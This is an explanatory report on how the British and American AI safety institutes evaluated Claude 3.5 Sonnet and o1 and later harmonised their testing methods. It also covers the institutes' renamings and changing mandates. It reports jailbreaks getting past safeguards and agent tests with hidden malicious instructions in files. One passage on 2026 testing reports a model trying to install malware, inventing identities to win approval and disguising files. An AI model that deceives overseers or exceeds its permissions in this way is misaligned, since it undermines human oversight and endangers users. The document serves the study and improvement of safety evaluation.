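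Specialists rated the difficulty of each challenge by the skills a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in the field, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The scale continues through experts to well-resourced states, but the institute had few tasks above apprentice level and none at state level.

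At the technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79% of the tasks, compared with 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. o1's score at the apprentice level is less certain because the o1 report gives two figures. The opening summary gives 46% for both models, while the detailed results and the short public version give 36% for o1 and 46% for Sonnet. The institute counted 13 tasks at this level. Six successes out of 13 make 46%, but no whole number of successes makes 36%, so 46% seems more likely to be right.

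Even if that is settled, the result is imprecise. With 13 tasks, a score of 46% has a standard error of about 14 points. The upgraded Sonnet's apprentice score rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, although it was the same model. The institute had counted 14 tasks at this level in November, so one more success and one fewer task could explain the rise. In December o1 and Sonnet both scored 46%, so comparing o1's score with Sonnet's 36% from the earlier report would suggest progress that the December test did not show.

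Both models did worst when they had to plan and carry out a longer attack. The upgraded Sonnet failed all eight such tasks that required apprentice-level skills or higher, and o1 failed every one it attempted at those levels. The British institute did not draw strong conclusions because it had not designed the tests to measure planning thoroughly.

With Sonnet, the institute also examined three failed or difficult tasks by hand. Testers gave the model hints or corrections to see how much help it needed. It often worked out part of the problem, and in one task it produced a correct plan, but it did not complete any of the three even with help. Such testing shows more about how useful a model is to a person than an automatic score does, because a person could supply a missing step. For o1, the institute wrote that it had too little time to find the upper limit of the model's hacking ability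 and that more manual work would have helped.

### Biology

The American institute took its biology questions from five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark about practical research work. The five cover DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in scientific papers. The benchmark's developers had also put the questions to experts with doctorate-level training, so the institute could compare the models with people.

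The experts could use software tools for the questions on sequences and cloning, so the institute gave the models similar tools. With these tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences. It matched them on tables but was significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. o1 also matched the experts on tables but did worse in the other four categories, though tools raised its score on sequences close to the human level.

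The scoring method affected these results. When the institute asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most frequent answer, the model matched the experts. The institute did not repeat this for the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. Unlike Pass@N, a majority vote does not require the user to recognise a correct answer, so a person without expertise could realistically use it to get better answers from a model.

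The institute also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests the models had been eliminating wrong options in the multiple-choice version. But the marking was strict, and many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

These scores and the comparison with experts don't show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The American institute tested ordinary research skills and, in the Sonnet report, acknowledged that it had not tested knowledge of weapons. It recommended studies in which people carry out laboratory work with and without AI. The British institute also tested biology but withheld its findings for both models, so the public biology results all come from one institute and one benchmark.

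### Software and AI development

A model that can improve other AI systems could speed up the whole field, or help someone build a specialised system for causing harm. The American institute measured this ability with MLAgentBench, in which an agent must make a machine-learning system more accurate or faster. One task is to train a program to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means the agent has not improved on the starting version, and 100% means it has matched the best human result.

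The upgraded Sonnet scored 57%, while the best comparison model scored 48% according to the report's summary and 46% according to its detailed table. The institute found that Sonnet's lead over its June version was not statistically significant. A month later, o1 scored 48%, compared with 49% for the best comparison model. When the institute took the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 reached 81% and o1-preview 78%, a gap also too small to distinguish the two models.

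The upgraded Sonnet's score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December. Between the two tests, the institute raised the limits from five attempts to ten and from 60 messages to 100. The December average also covers only eight of the nine tasks the institute listed, because the results omit one that involves predicting house prices. The omission does not explain the fall, since Sonnet's November score without that task would have been 58%. On a task about speeding up a language model, the June version of Sonnet dropped from 47% to 3%. Comparisons between models within each report are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons across the two reports.

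The British institute tested software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning with 14 groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. The upgraded Sonnet scored 66% in software engineering, against 64% for its June version, and 47% in general reasoning, against 35% for GPT-4o.

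o1 did worse than Sonnet at software engineering, at 50% to 67%, and was level with o1-preview in general reasoning. Its results were uneven. On tasks in which the agent must notice that its tools are faulty, it succeeded 24% of the time and o1-preview 73%, although o1 led on a set of assistant questions that require web browsing. Neither o1 nor Sonnet was much use on the machine-learning tasks, where each succeeded 2% of the time in December. For the tasks that take an expert an hour or more, o1's Pass@10 score was 50% with a standard error of 24 points, which leaves its real ability almost unknown.

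The scores also do not show how a model worked. British staff read the upgraded Sonnet's attempts to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences and found that it tried a wider variety of solutions than the other models. But it did not test its programs on a small part of the data first, and it often started with a plausible solution instead of investigating the problem.

### Sonnet's safeguards

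Both institutes found that jailbreaks could get past the safeguards they tested. In the American tests, the upgraded Sonnet gave no useful help with 98% of the harmful requests when testers asked directly. With each of the four jailbreaks the institute reported on, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 on a five-point helpfulness scale. The British institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

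The upgraded Sonnet was more vulnerable than the June version to one jailbreak and less vulnerable to another. A third, which the British institute had developed against the June version, succeeded on 99% of one set of requests with that version and 78% with the upgraded one. Over five attempts, its success rate on the upgraded model rose to 98%. Pass@N measures this effect of repetition, which matters because a safeguard that blocks one request in five offers little protection against someone who keeps trying.

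The two institutes came closest to checking each other in the jailbreak tests. The American testers used the same British jailbreak and took their requests from the same public collection, but the scores are not directly comparable because the British counted whether the model complied, while the Americans graded how helpful its answer was. Both used a language model as the judge. The American judge was a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet itself, which the institute chose because it would not refuse to grade harmful material. British staff checked at least 80 randomly chosen answers for each combination of model, jailbreak and question set, and agreed with their judge more than 90% of the time. The Americans had adjusted their judge to match staff scores on 50 answers, but acknowledged that staff had scored these by intuition, without a written standard.

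NIST added two qualifications in the public summary. A company can prevent misuse by means other than the model's safeguards, so these results do not determine how risky the product is. What counts as a harmful request is also often subjective, and may differ between the United States and the United Kingdom. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards. The version they received lacked some protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have shown little about the finished product.

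### What the institutes did not claim

In both technical reports, the institutes warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release", because they had measured only some of the abilities that might cause harm. To estimate the actual danger, they would also have needed to know who might misuse the model, how, and what else might stop them.

The institutes had limited time with the models, which affected every result. Users have months to learn how to get the best out of a model, so the institutes expected them to find techniques that the testers had missed. The testers also spent much less on each task than a human specialist would have cost, which may have kept the scores down. UK AISI has since shown that raising the limits on an agent's computing resources changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field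 seems to advance.

The early version of o1 made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They wrote that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests. British staff had also corrected their software-engineering agent after trying it on the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o, but not on o1. The early version's 50% in software engineering may therefore understate what the released model could do, though the published results aren't enough to tell by how much.

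The British institute reported faults in the Sonnet test. It had run some software tasks fewer times than intended and might have recorded some technical failures as failures of the model. It thought it had fixed most of these errors. Disclosing them makes the reports more useful because it helps outsiders see which scores to distrust.

### How critics and defenders read the reports

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, treats the Sonnet results as a warning. It concludes from the model's strong score on DNA and protein sequences and the failure of its safeguards that a model could help someone create a harmful organism. It argues that in another industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and the company would delay later versions. Neither happened with Sonnet. The group wanted Congress, at a minimum, to give the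 American institute formal authority and let it continue its work.

The group is right that the findings had no automatic consequences. Anthropic received initial results before the release, but the institutes' report does not describe any change the company made in response. The comparison with a recall is weaker, because a recall requires a product to have failed a standard, and the institutes had not set one. Sonnet's strong result on sequences was also one of five results, and the test did not measure the ability to produce a dangerous organism.

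Other critics doubted that a short test could find a model's most dangerous abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* makes this argument about the British test of the June version, inferring from Anthropic's documentation that the institute had only the shallowest access. Users with more time and better techniques might later find abilities the evaluators had missed. The institutes accepted much of this criticism in their reports on the autumn tests, and they used practice runs to try to reduce the problem.

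OpenAI's own tests of o1 drew a similar complaint from thezvi, who argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the company had mostly tested an earlier version and had drawn out so little of its ability that the scores were not credible. This criticism does not apply directly to the institutes, whose results OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions but does not include. The institutes also tested what OpenAI called "a version of the o1 model", which had known faults, but they were more open about this and published the effect on their tests along with the scores.

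The institutes defended the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing, arguing that independent assessments make future evaluations more precise and help governments stay ahead of new risks. The published details partly support this defence, since an outsider can see the number of tasks, the limits on each attempt and the standard errors, and can find inconsistencies such as the two apprentice scores. It is a weaker answer to people who wanted the tests to influence a release, because the institutes published each report only after the model was on sale.

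### Results from an earlier generation

Newer models have surpassed both Sonnet and o1, which struggled with apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2024. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2025 models began completing hacking tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. They complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

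The 2024 scores have little value as a guide to present risks, but they remain useful for studying how two governments tested the same unreleased model. A laboratory that wants to repeat the American tests can still obtain Cybench, LAB-Bench and MLAgentBench, but it cannot repeat most of the British hacking tests because the British institute kept those tasks private.

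## Making two institutes' results comparable

Two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores. A benchmark supplies questions and correct answers, but each team still decides how to word the prompt, whether to show the model worked examples, how long its answers may be, how to mark them, and what temperature to use, which controls how random the answers are. The teams may also be using different copies of the model, since a host can store the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, which can change its answers. A gap between two scores may reflect any of these differences, or a software fault, rather than the model's ability.

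The American, British and Singaporean institutes studied the problem in October and November 2024 by running the same benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download and run this open-weight model, so the institutes did not need to negotiate access with its developer, Meta.

### The Llama 3.1 trial

The three institutes chose public benchmarks, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes:

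- GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems in words
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something
- MMMLU, a test in 14 languages

Network members acknowledged that the benchmarks GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that strong models score too highly for the tests to tell them apart. They used the benchmarks anyway because they wanted to learn how to test jointly, not to discover anything new about Llama. The teams' technical experts met every week and recorded their prompts and settings. They also ran the model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to see how testing tools could work together.

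| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the logs together and traced the differences to two causes. One was the token limit, which caps the length of the output and can cut the model off in the middle of its working if set too low. The other was parsing, the step in which software picks the final answer out of the text. A parser that looks in the wrong place marks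 a correct answer wrong.

After the corrections, a gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points. If these are standard errors, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points, half the size of the gap. The two teams used the same benchmark, so there was probably still some small difference in method, which margins of this kind do not account for. In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI warned that their error bars did not show how much the results might change with a different agent design.

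On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives). Suppose the correct answer is "1969" and the model writes "in July 1969". Recall is perfect, but only one word in three matches, so F1 is 0.5. Instructions to answer briefly would raise the score without making the model any better at reading. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and scored 9.4 points more than the British team. None of the three scores was a mistake, so the institutes compared the range of results from the different prompts and discussed when this much tuning is appropriate.

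Only the American institute's run on MMMLU appears in the findings, so there is no second result to compare it with. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of that gap might come from the test, because the American team gave the model examples of reasoning in English for every language. The Network suggested writing the examples in each language with the help of native speakers. It also discussed registering experiment plans in advance and agreeing beforehand how to report negative results.

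### The promised test of a public model

The Llama trial fits the wording of the UK–US memorandum's promise to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Both institutes tested a model that anyone could obtain, compared their results and published them. The memorandum's published summary does not exclude a third partner or specify what the test should measure.

Neither government appears to have said publicly that the trial fulfilled the promise, and the Network's account of the trial does not mention the memorandum. Ilott and Leung wrote that same month that the two institutes had already carried out several joint exercises, so an unpublished test may have fulfilled the promise earlier. The trial checked whether one institute could reproduce another's score, which the Sonnet and o1 tests mostly did not, although school maths and reading comprehension arguably reveal little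 about danger.

### Inspect

Shared software removes some of the differences that the Llama teams had to track down by hand. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) dates the open-source release of Inspect to 10 May 2024, while Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) puts the launch in April. Hogarth, the British institute's chair, hoped that Inspect would be a "building block" for other institutes.

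*Inspect*, the guide to UK AISI's evaluation software, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the questions and target answers. Solvers control the steps between question and answer, such as adding instructions, asking the model to check its own work or running it as an agent. Scorers compare the result with the target. In the guide's example, the dataset contains short stories about people moving objects between rooms, and the model must work out where a character will look for a sweater. The solvers make the model reason, answer and criticise its answer, and a language model then marks the result.

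With Inspect, a tester can run the same evaluation on models from different companies by changing one line of a command. Inspect also logs each run, so a partner can read the exact exchange behind a surprising score. A related collection, Inspect Evals, has ready-made versions of common benchmarks. UK AISI described it as a first step towards addressing the lack of shared measurement standards.

Two teams that use Inspect each choose their own prompt, temperature and number of attempts, so they can still get different scores. They can find the reason more easily because these choices are in the code and the logs.

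For its Cybench test of o1, the American institute changed the public code to run agents based on Inspect and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. The agents had standard security tools, and commands timed out after 180 seconds. These changes made the test easier to share, but they mean its scores are not strictly comparable with those from the original Stanford version. CAISI later put its version of Cybench and the agents online, and other institutes used them in 2025.

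### The 2025 test of AI agents

The Network published the results of its third joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the exercise was again meant to study methods, because agent testing was still at an early stage. The British institute led a strand on cyberattacks, and the Singaporean institute led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

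In the cyber strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, called E and F, on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and the 79-task Intercode. They began with the same baseline settings to make sure their set-ups agreed. Each then changed particular settings, such as the temperature, token limit, prompt or tools, while holding the rest constant.

The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no statistically significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Repeating each task reduced the uncertainty, but attempts beyond about the fifth added little.

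Temperature affected the two models differently, partly because they had different values for other settings that also limit randomness, so the same temperature did not give both models the same conditions. In the published account's detailed analysis, Model E's success rate fell at higher temperatures and Model F's barely changed, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the swapped version. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, since the statistics and charts support it.

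Faults in the tasks also lowered some scores. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, although a more capable model might have worked around many of these faults. Sharing software does not prevent this kind of error, because institutes that run the same broken task will get matching results that may all underestimate the model.

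Reading the logs is the main defence against misleading comparisons. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), co-written by researchers from UK AISI and CAISI, sets out a method and illustrates it with an Inspect version of Cybench. In its example, a model scored lower than expected, and the logs showed that it had sometimes refused a step as too dangerous, so the score partly measured its willingness to help. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because the models phrased them in different ways.

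### Comparing results across languages

In the strand on fraud and leaks, the Singaporean institute ran all the main tests on Moonshot and sent the records to the other participants for marking. This removed most differences in software but left differences in judgement. Each of the nine languages had 156 tasks. Some were requests to do something harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but either a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was vague enough that the agent might send private data to the wrong person.

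Two models, A and B, acted as agents, and two more, C and D, judged whether they had behaved safely. People fluent in each language marked the same records, with the judges' verdicts kept apart from the main marking sheet. Model C disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%, and the judge models were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent had to transfer money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. UK AISI concluded that such models could not yet reliably replace human evaluators for this work.

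Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%, but these averages are hard to interpret because an agent passes a harmful task by refusing it and a harmless one by completing it. The French institute therefore recommended scoring the two types separately. Canada's institute found that Model B did better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information, and suspected that the model was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi. If so, the model would become less safe as its Farsi improved. Translation errors also broke some of the simulated tools, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent was being cautious or had failed.

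The sample was small, with one run for each model and language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Even the English reference score varies within the publication, with Model A's pass rate given as 57% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter.

### The missing American participant

The published list of participants includes representatives from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but none from the US. Seah and colleagues give no reason, and neither CAISI nor NIST appears to have given one. The US had not left the Network, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those represented at the Network's meeting that July.

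The US was also absent before its institute changed its name in June 2025. The Network published its second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, in February 2025. The department names no US participant in its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The US contributed indirectly to the agent test, through CAISI's version of Cybench.

### What the Network agreed in 2026

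CAISI was more visible in the Network's work on common guidance. It hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the Network published the resulting points of agreement on 13 February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight of them. Members agreed that evaluators should, among other things, decide what to measure before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults and report uncertainty. They did not settle how much to disclose when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, or how flexible a common report template should be.

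In July 2026 the Network, by then renamed NAAIMES, published its first full guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators always to mark answers in the same way, but says that whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Under this rule, the Llama teams' difference in parsing on GSM8K was a fault to correct. The American team's better prompt on SQuAD2.0 was legitimate if the aim was to find the model's best performance, but misleading if the aim was to compare models under identical conditions.

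The guidance also warns against tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score. It suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. These shares are a rule of thumb. The number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share of the total, so a smaller share would be enough for a very large benchmark. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, the suggested shares would leave eight to twelve for the final score.

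Evaluators should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the code and all the settings. The same model can have different abilities on different hosts, and its answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. NAAIMES therefore recommends a small trial run and a comparison with the developer's published scores before the full test. It names Inspect and Moonshot as suitable software but requires neither.

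The guidance covers only automated tests, which are marked by software or another model, and it does not explain how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and studies with human participants, although the institutes use all three to look for serious risks. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network planned to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

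## New names, new mandates and the 2025 technology deal

While technical staff at the British and American institutes compared methods, their governments were changing what they wanted from the institutes. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. That September, they also described the partnership in new terms as part of a much wider technology deal, which the US suspended within three months.

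### The British institute's new name

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute's work would not change, but it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

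The decision on bias fits poorly with the promise of unchanged work, because the institute's founding paper of 2023 listed bias and manipulation among the harms to society that it would test for. Most of the original programme has survived, however. The AI Security Institute's home page features a large study of how chatbots persuade people, and the institute still studies loss of control. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, researchers testing Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 saw it try to install malicious software, invent identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrite files to look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to do so, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

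### The American institute's new tasks

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he criticised "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute relied on voluntary agreements and had no power to restrict companies, so the change gave them no new legal freedom.

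The centre stayed within NIST and kept much of its work. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy, the centre's tasks included security guidelines, help with voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. It was also to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. On its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre narrows these to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

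The centre also assesses AI systems from countries the US regards as adversaries and looks for hidden back doors in them. In 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

That part of the mandate could strain the partnership with London. In 2024 the two governments planned to work with other countries on international standards. The American centre can still do so, but its British colleagues now have to consider whether an American proposal is meant to improve a test or to favour American companies. The UK is also one of the governments whose technology rules Washington opposes.

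Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new focus. Its president, Brad Carson, said it reflected an understanding in the administration that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". The group also wanted Congress to give the centre enough money and authority to do the work.

A third name followed in autumn 2026. In late September, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's old AI landing page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on 30 September. By 12 October, news reports were calling the centre CAISSI. The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISSI's tasks closely match those of 2025, with "SI"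 in place of "AI".

### Who leads the institutes

The American centre has had no permanent director since July 2026. Collin Burns lost the job in April, days after he started, reportedly because the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official described Fall's appointment as an interim arrangement from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and Lutnick remained Commerce Secretary.

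The White House has since become more closely involved with the centre. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there to work under Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). By then, Cairncross's office was changing leaders. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would run it until the Senate confirmed a successor.

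Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent ministry, on his first day as UK prime minister in 2026. Liz Kendall, who had followed Kyle as Technology Secretary, left the government, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, according to the computing society BCS. Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister, splitting his time between the business department and the Cabinet Office.

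It is unclear which of the two now houses the institute, whose website still named DSIT at the end of November. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in 2024, became vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her former colleague Ollie Ilott leads that taskforce from the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

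Both institutes have moved closer to their heads of government, but the British one has more continuity and far more money. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and the American centre's at $10 million.

### The clause on the two institutes

Trump and Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. It covers AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology and several smaller subjects. BritishAmerican Business' *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* counts 27 commitments, including the partnership between the institutes. The table compares the partnership clause in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* with the published summary of the 2024 memorandum.

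| Subject | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | An interoperable programme of work on AI safety | "A shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" |
| Testing | A shared approach to evaluations and at least one joint test | Best practice in metrology |
| Models | Sharing information and joint technical research | Better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities |
| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | Best practice in developing standards for AI models |
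| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |

NIST has traditionally worked on metrology, the science of measurement. For AI, this includes determining what a test score measures, how precise it is and whether another laboratory would get the same result. The institutes had faced this problem in the Llama trial. A shared measurement method can make later joint tests more reliable, but two institutes can develop such a method without testing the same unreleased model.

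The governments no longer promised a joint test or an exchange of information between the institutes, but they introduced the list of activities with "including through", so it does not exclude either. At the start of the deal's AI section, they also planned to use their expertise in evaluations "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". Under that wording, good tests help companies that want to sell models as well as officials who worry about misuse.

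The wording on capabilities has changed slightly. The 2024 press releases included a promise to share information about both the capabilities and the risks of AI models, while the new clause mentions only capabilities. An institute can hardly study whether a model could write a working cyberattack without learning something about the risk, though it would need further work to estimate who might use that ability and how much harm they could do.

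The governments made the commitment on staff firmer by dropping the word "explore", but still gave no numbers, dates or budget. A week after the signing, CAISI repeated the aims on measurement, standards and capabilities almost word for word in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but left out the exchange of talent.

American officials described the clause more strongly than the text supports. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, but the signed text refers only to "advancing" it. A month later, the US and Japan did use "refocusing" in the clause on their own institutes.

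### Continuity or a narrower partnership

The 2025 deal uses the word "safety" only in the part on nuclear energy. Those who think the partnership continued under a new label can point to the institutes' later work. In the same September statement, CAISI reported that it had recently worked with the British institute to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The two institutes' 2024 tests covered hacking, biology and safeguards, which also fit under "security". The new vocabulary may even have protected the work in Washington, where the administration was hostile to rules made in the name of safety.

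The argument that the partnership narrowed rests on what the governments left out in 2025. In 2024 they had planned joint research towards "sociotechnical policy alignment", which reached beyond the models themselves. The 2025 clause has no equivalent, and by then the British institute had stopped focusing on bias. In November 2026 Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research group, made a related criticism, telling the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national security matter at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He was speaking about the officials Trump had chosen to lead AI policy, but the objection applies equally to a partnership defined by security.

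Much of the disagreement is about which dangers count as security risks. Under both governments' present wording, a model that helps a terrorist clearly counts and a hiring system that discriminates clearly does not. Loss of control is less settled, because the British institute treats it as part of its work while CAISI's task list does not mention it, though the phrase "demonstrable risks" could cover it. The partnership therefore seems to have continued where the two mandates overlap and narrowed elsewhere. The change was larger for the US than for the UK, since only the American institute took on promoting its country's dominance.

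### Whether the 2024 memorandum still stands

Neither government appears to have said publicly that the 2025 deal replaced the April 2024 memorandum. The deal does not name the memorandum. The governments wrote that they did not intend the deal "to alter or affect any existing agreements" between them, which suggests they meant to leave earlier arrangements in place.

British treaty guidance discourages the word "agreement" in memoranda, so a strict reader could argue that "agreements" in the sentence does not cover a non-binding document like the 2024 memorandum. Even on that reading, nothing in the deal cancels the memorandum. It most likely still stands, unless the unpublished full text contains an end date that has passed or one government has quietly withdrawn.

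The 2025 deal is not binding either and commits neither side to spending money. The law firm Hogan Lovells' analysis, *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), found it "relatively light on detail" and noted that neither government had to change its laws. The institutes can cooperate with or without either document, as long as their governments let them. The deal did add a political condition, since it becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade arrangement the two countries agreed in May 2025.

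### The suspension and partial restart

The US used that condition in December 2025. Officials confirmed on 15 December that it had suspended implementation, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The next day Kratsios wrote that the UK had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work could resume. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials. Kyle, who had renamed the institute while he was Technology Secretary, was by then Business and Trade Secretary and negotiating the trade deal that held up the technology one.

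The US had not withdrawn. Withdrawal required written notice, and the deal would then have ended after 180 days unless the two sides agreed on a date. The deal also provides for a ministerial working group within six months of becoming operative and a yearly review of progress. Because the start depends on trade talks and not on a set date, it is hard to say whether either period has begun.

Talks restarted tentatively in February 2026, but on other subjects. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* mentions civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. Varun Chandra, Starmer's trade envoy, had agreed to resume the nuclear part with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer at Davos in January, according to Liberal.gr's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's report. British officials had also held constructive talks with Kratsios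 about technology, but the AI and quantum parts were not moving, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian news agency РИА Новости.

The stalled AI section includes the clause on the institutes, but there is no public evidence that the suspension stopped their work. CAISI hosted the Network, including the British institute, in San Diego that December, and in 2026 staff from both institutes co-wrote a paper on analysing test logs. The institutes had worked together before the deal existed and needed no new money from it. The pause may have delayed the promised exchange of talent, but neither government had set a date for it.

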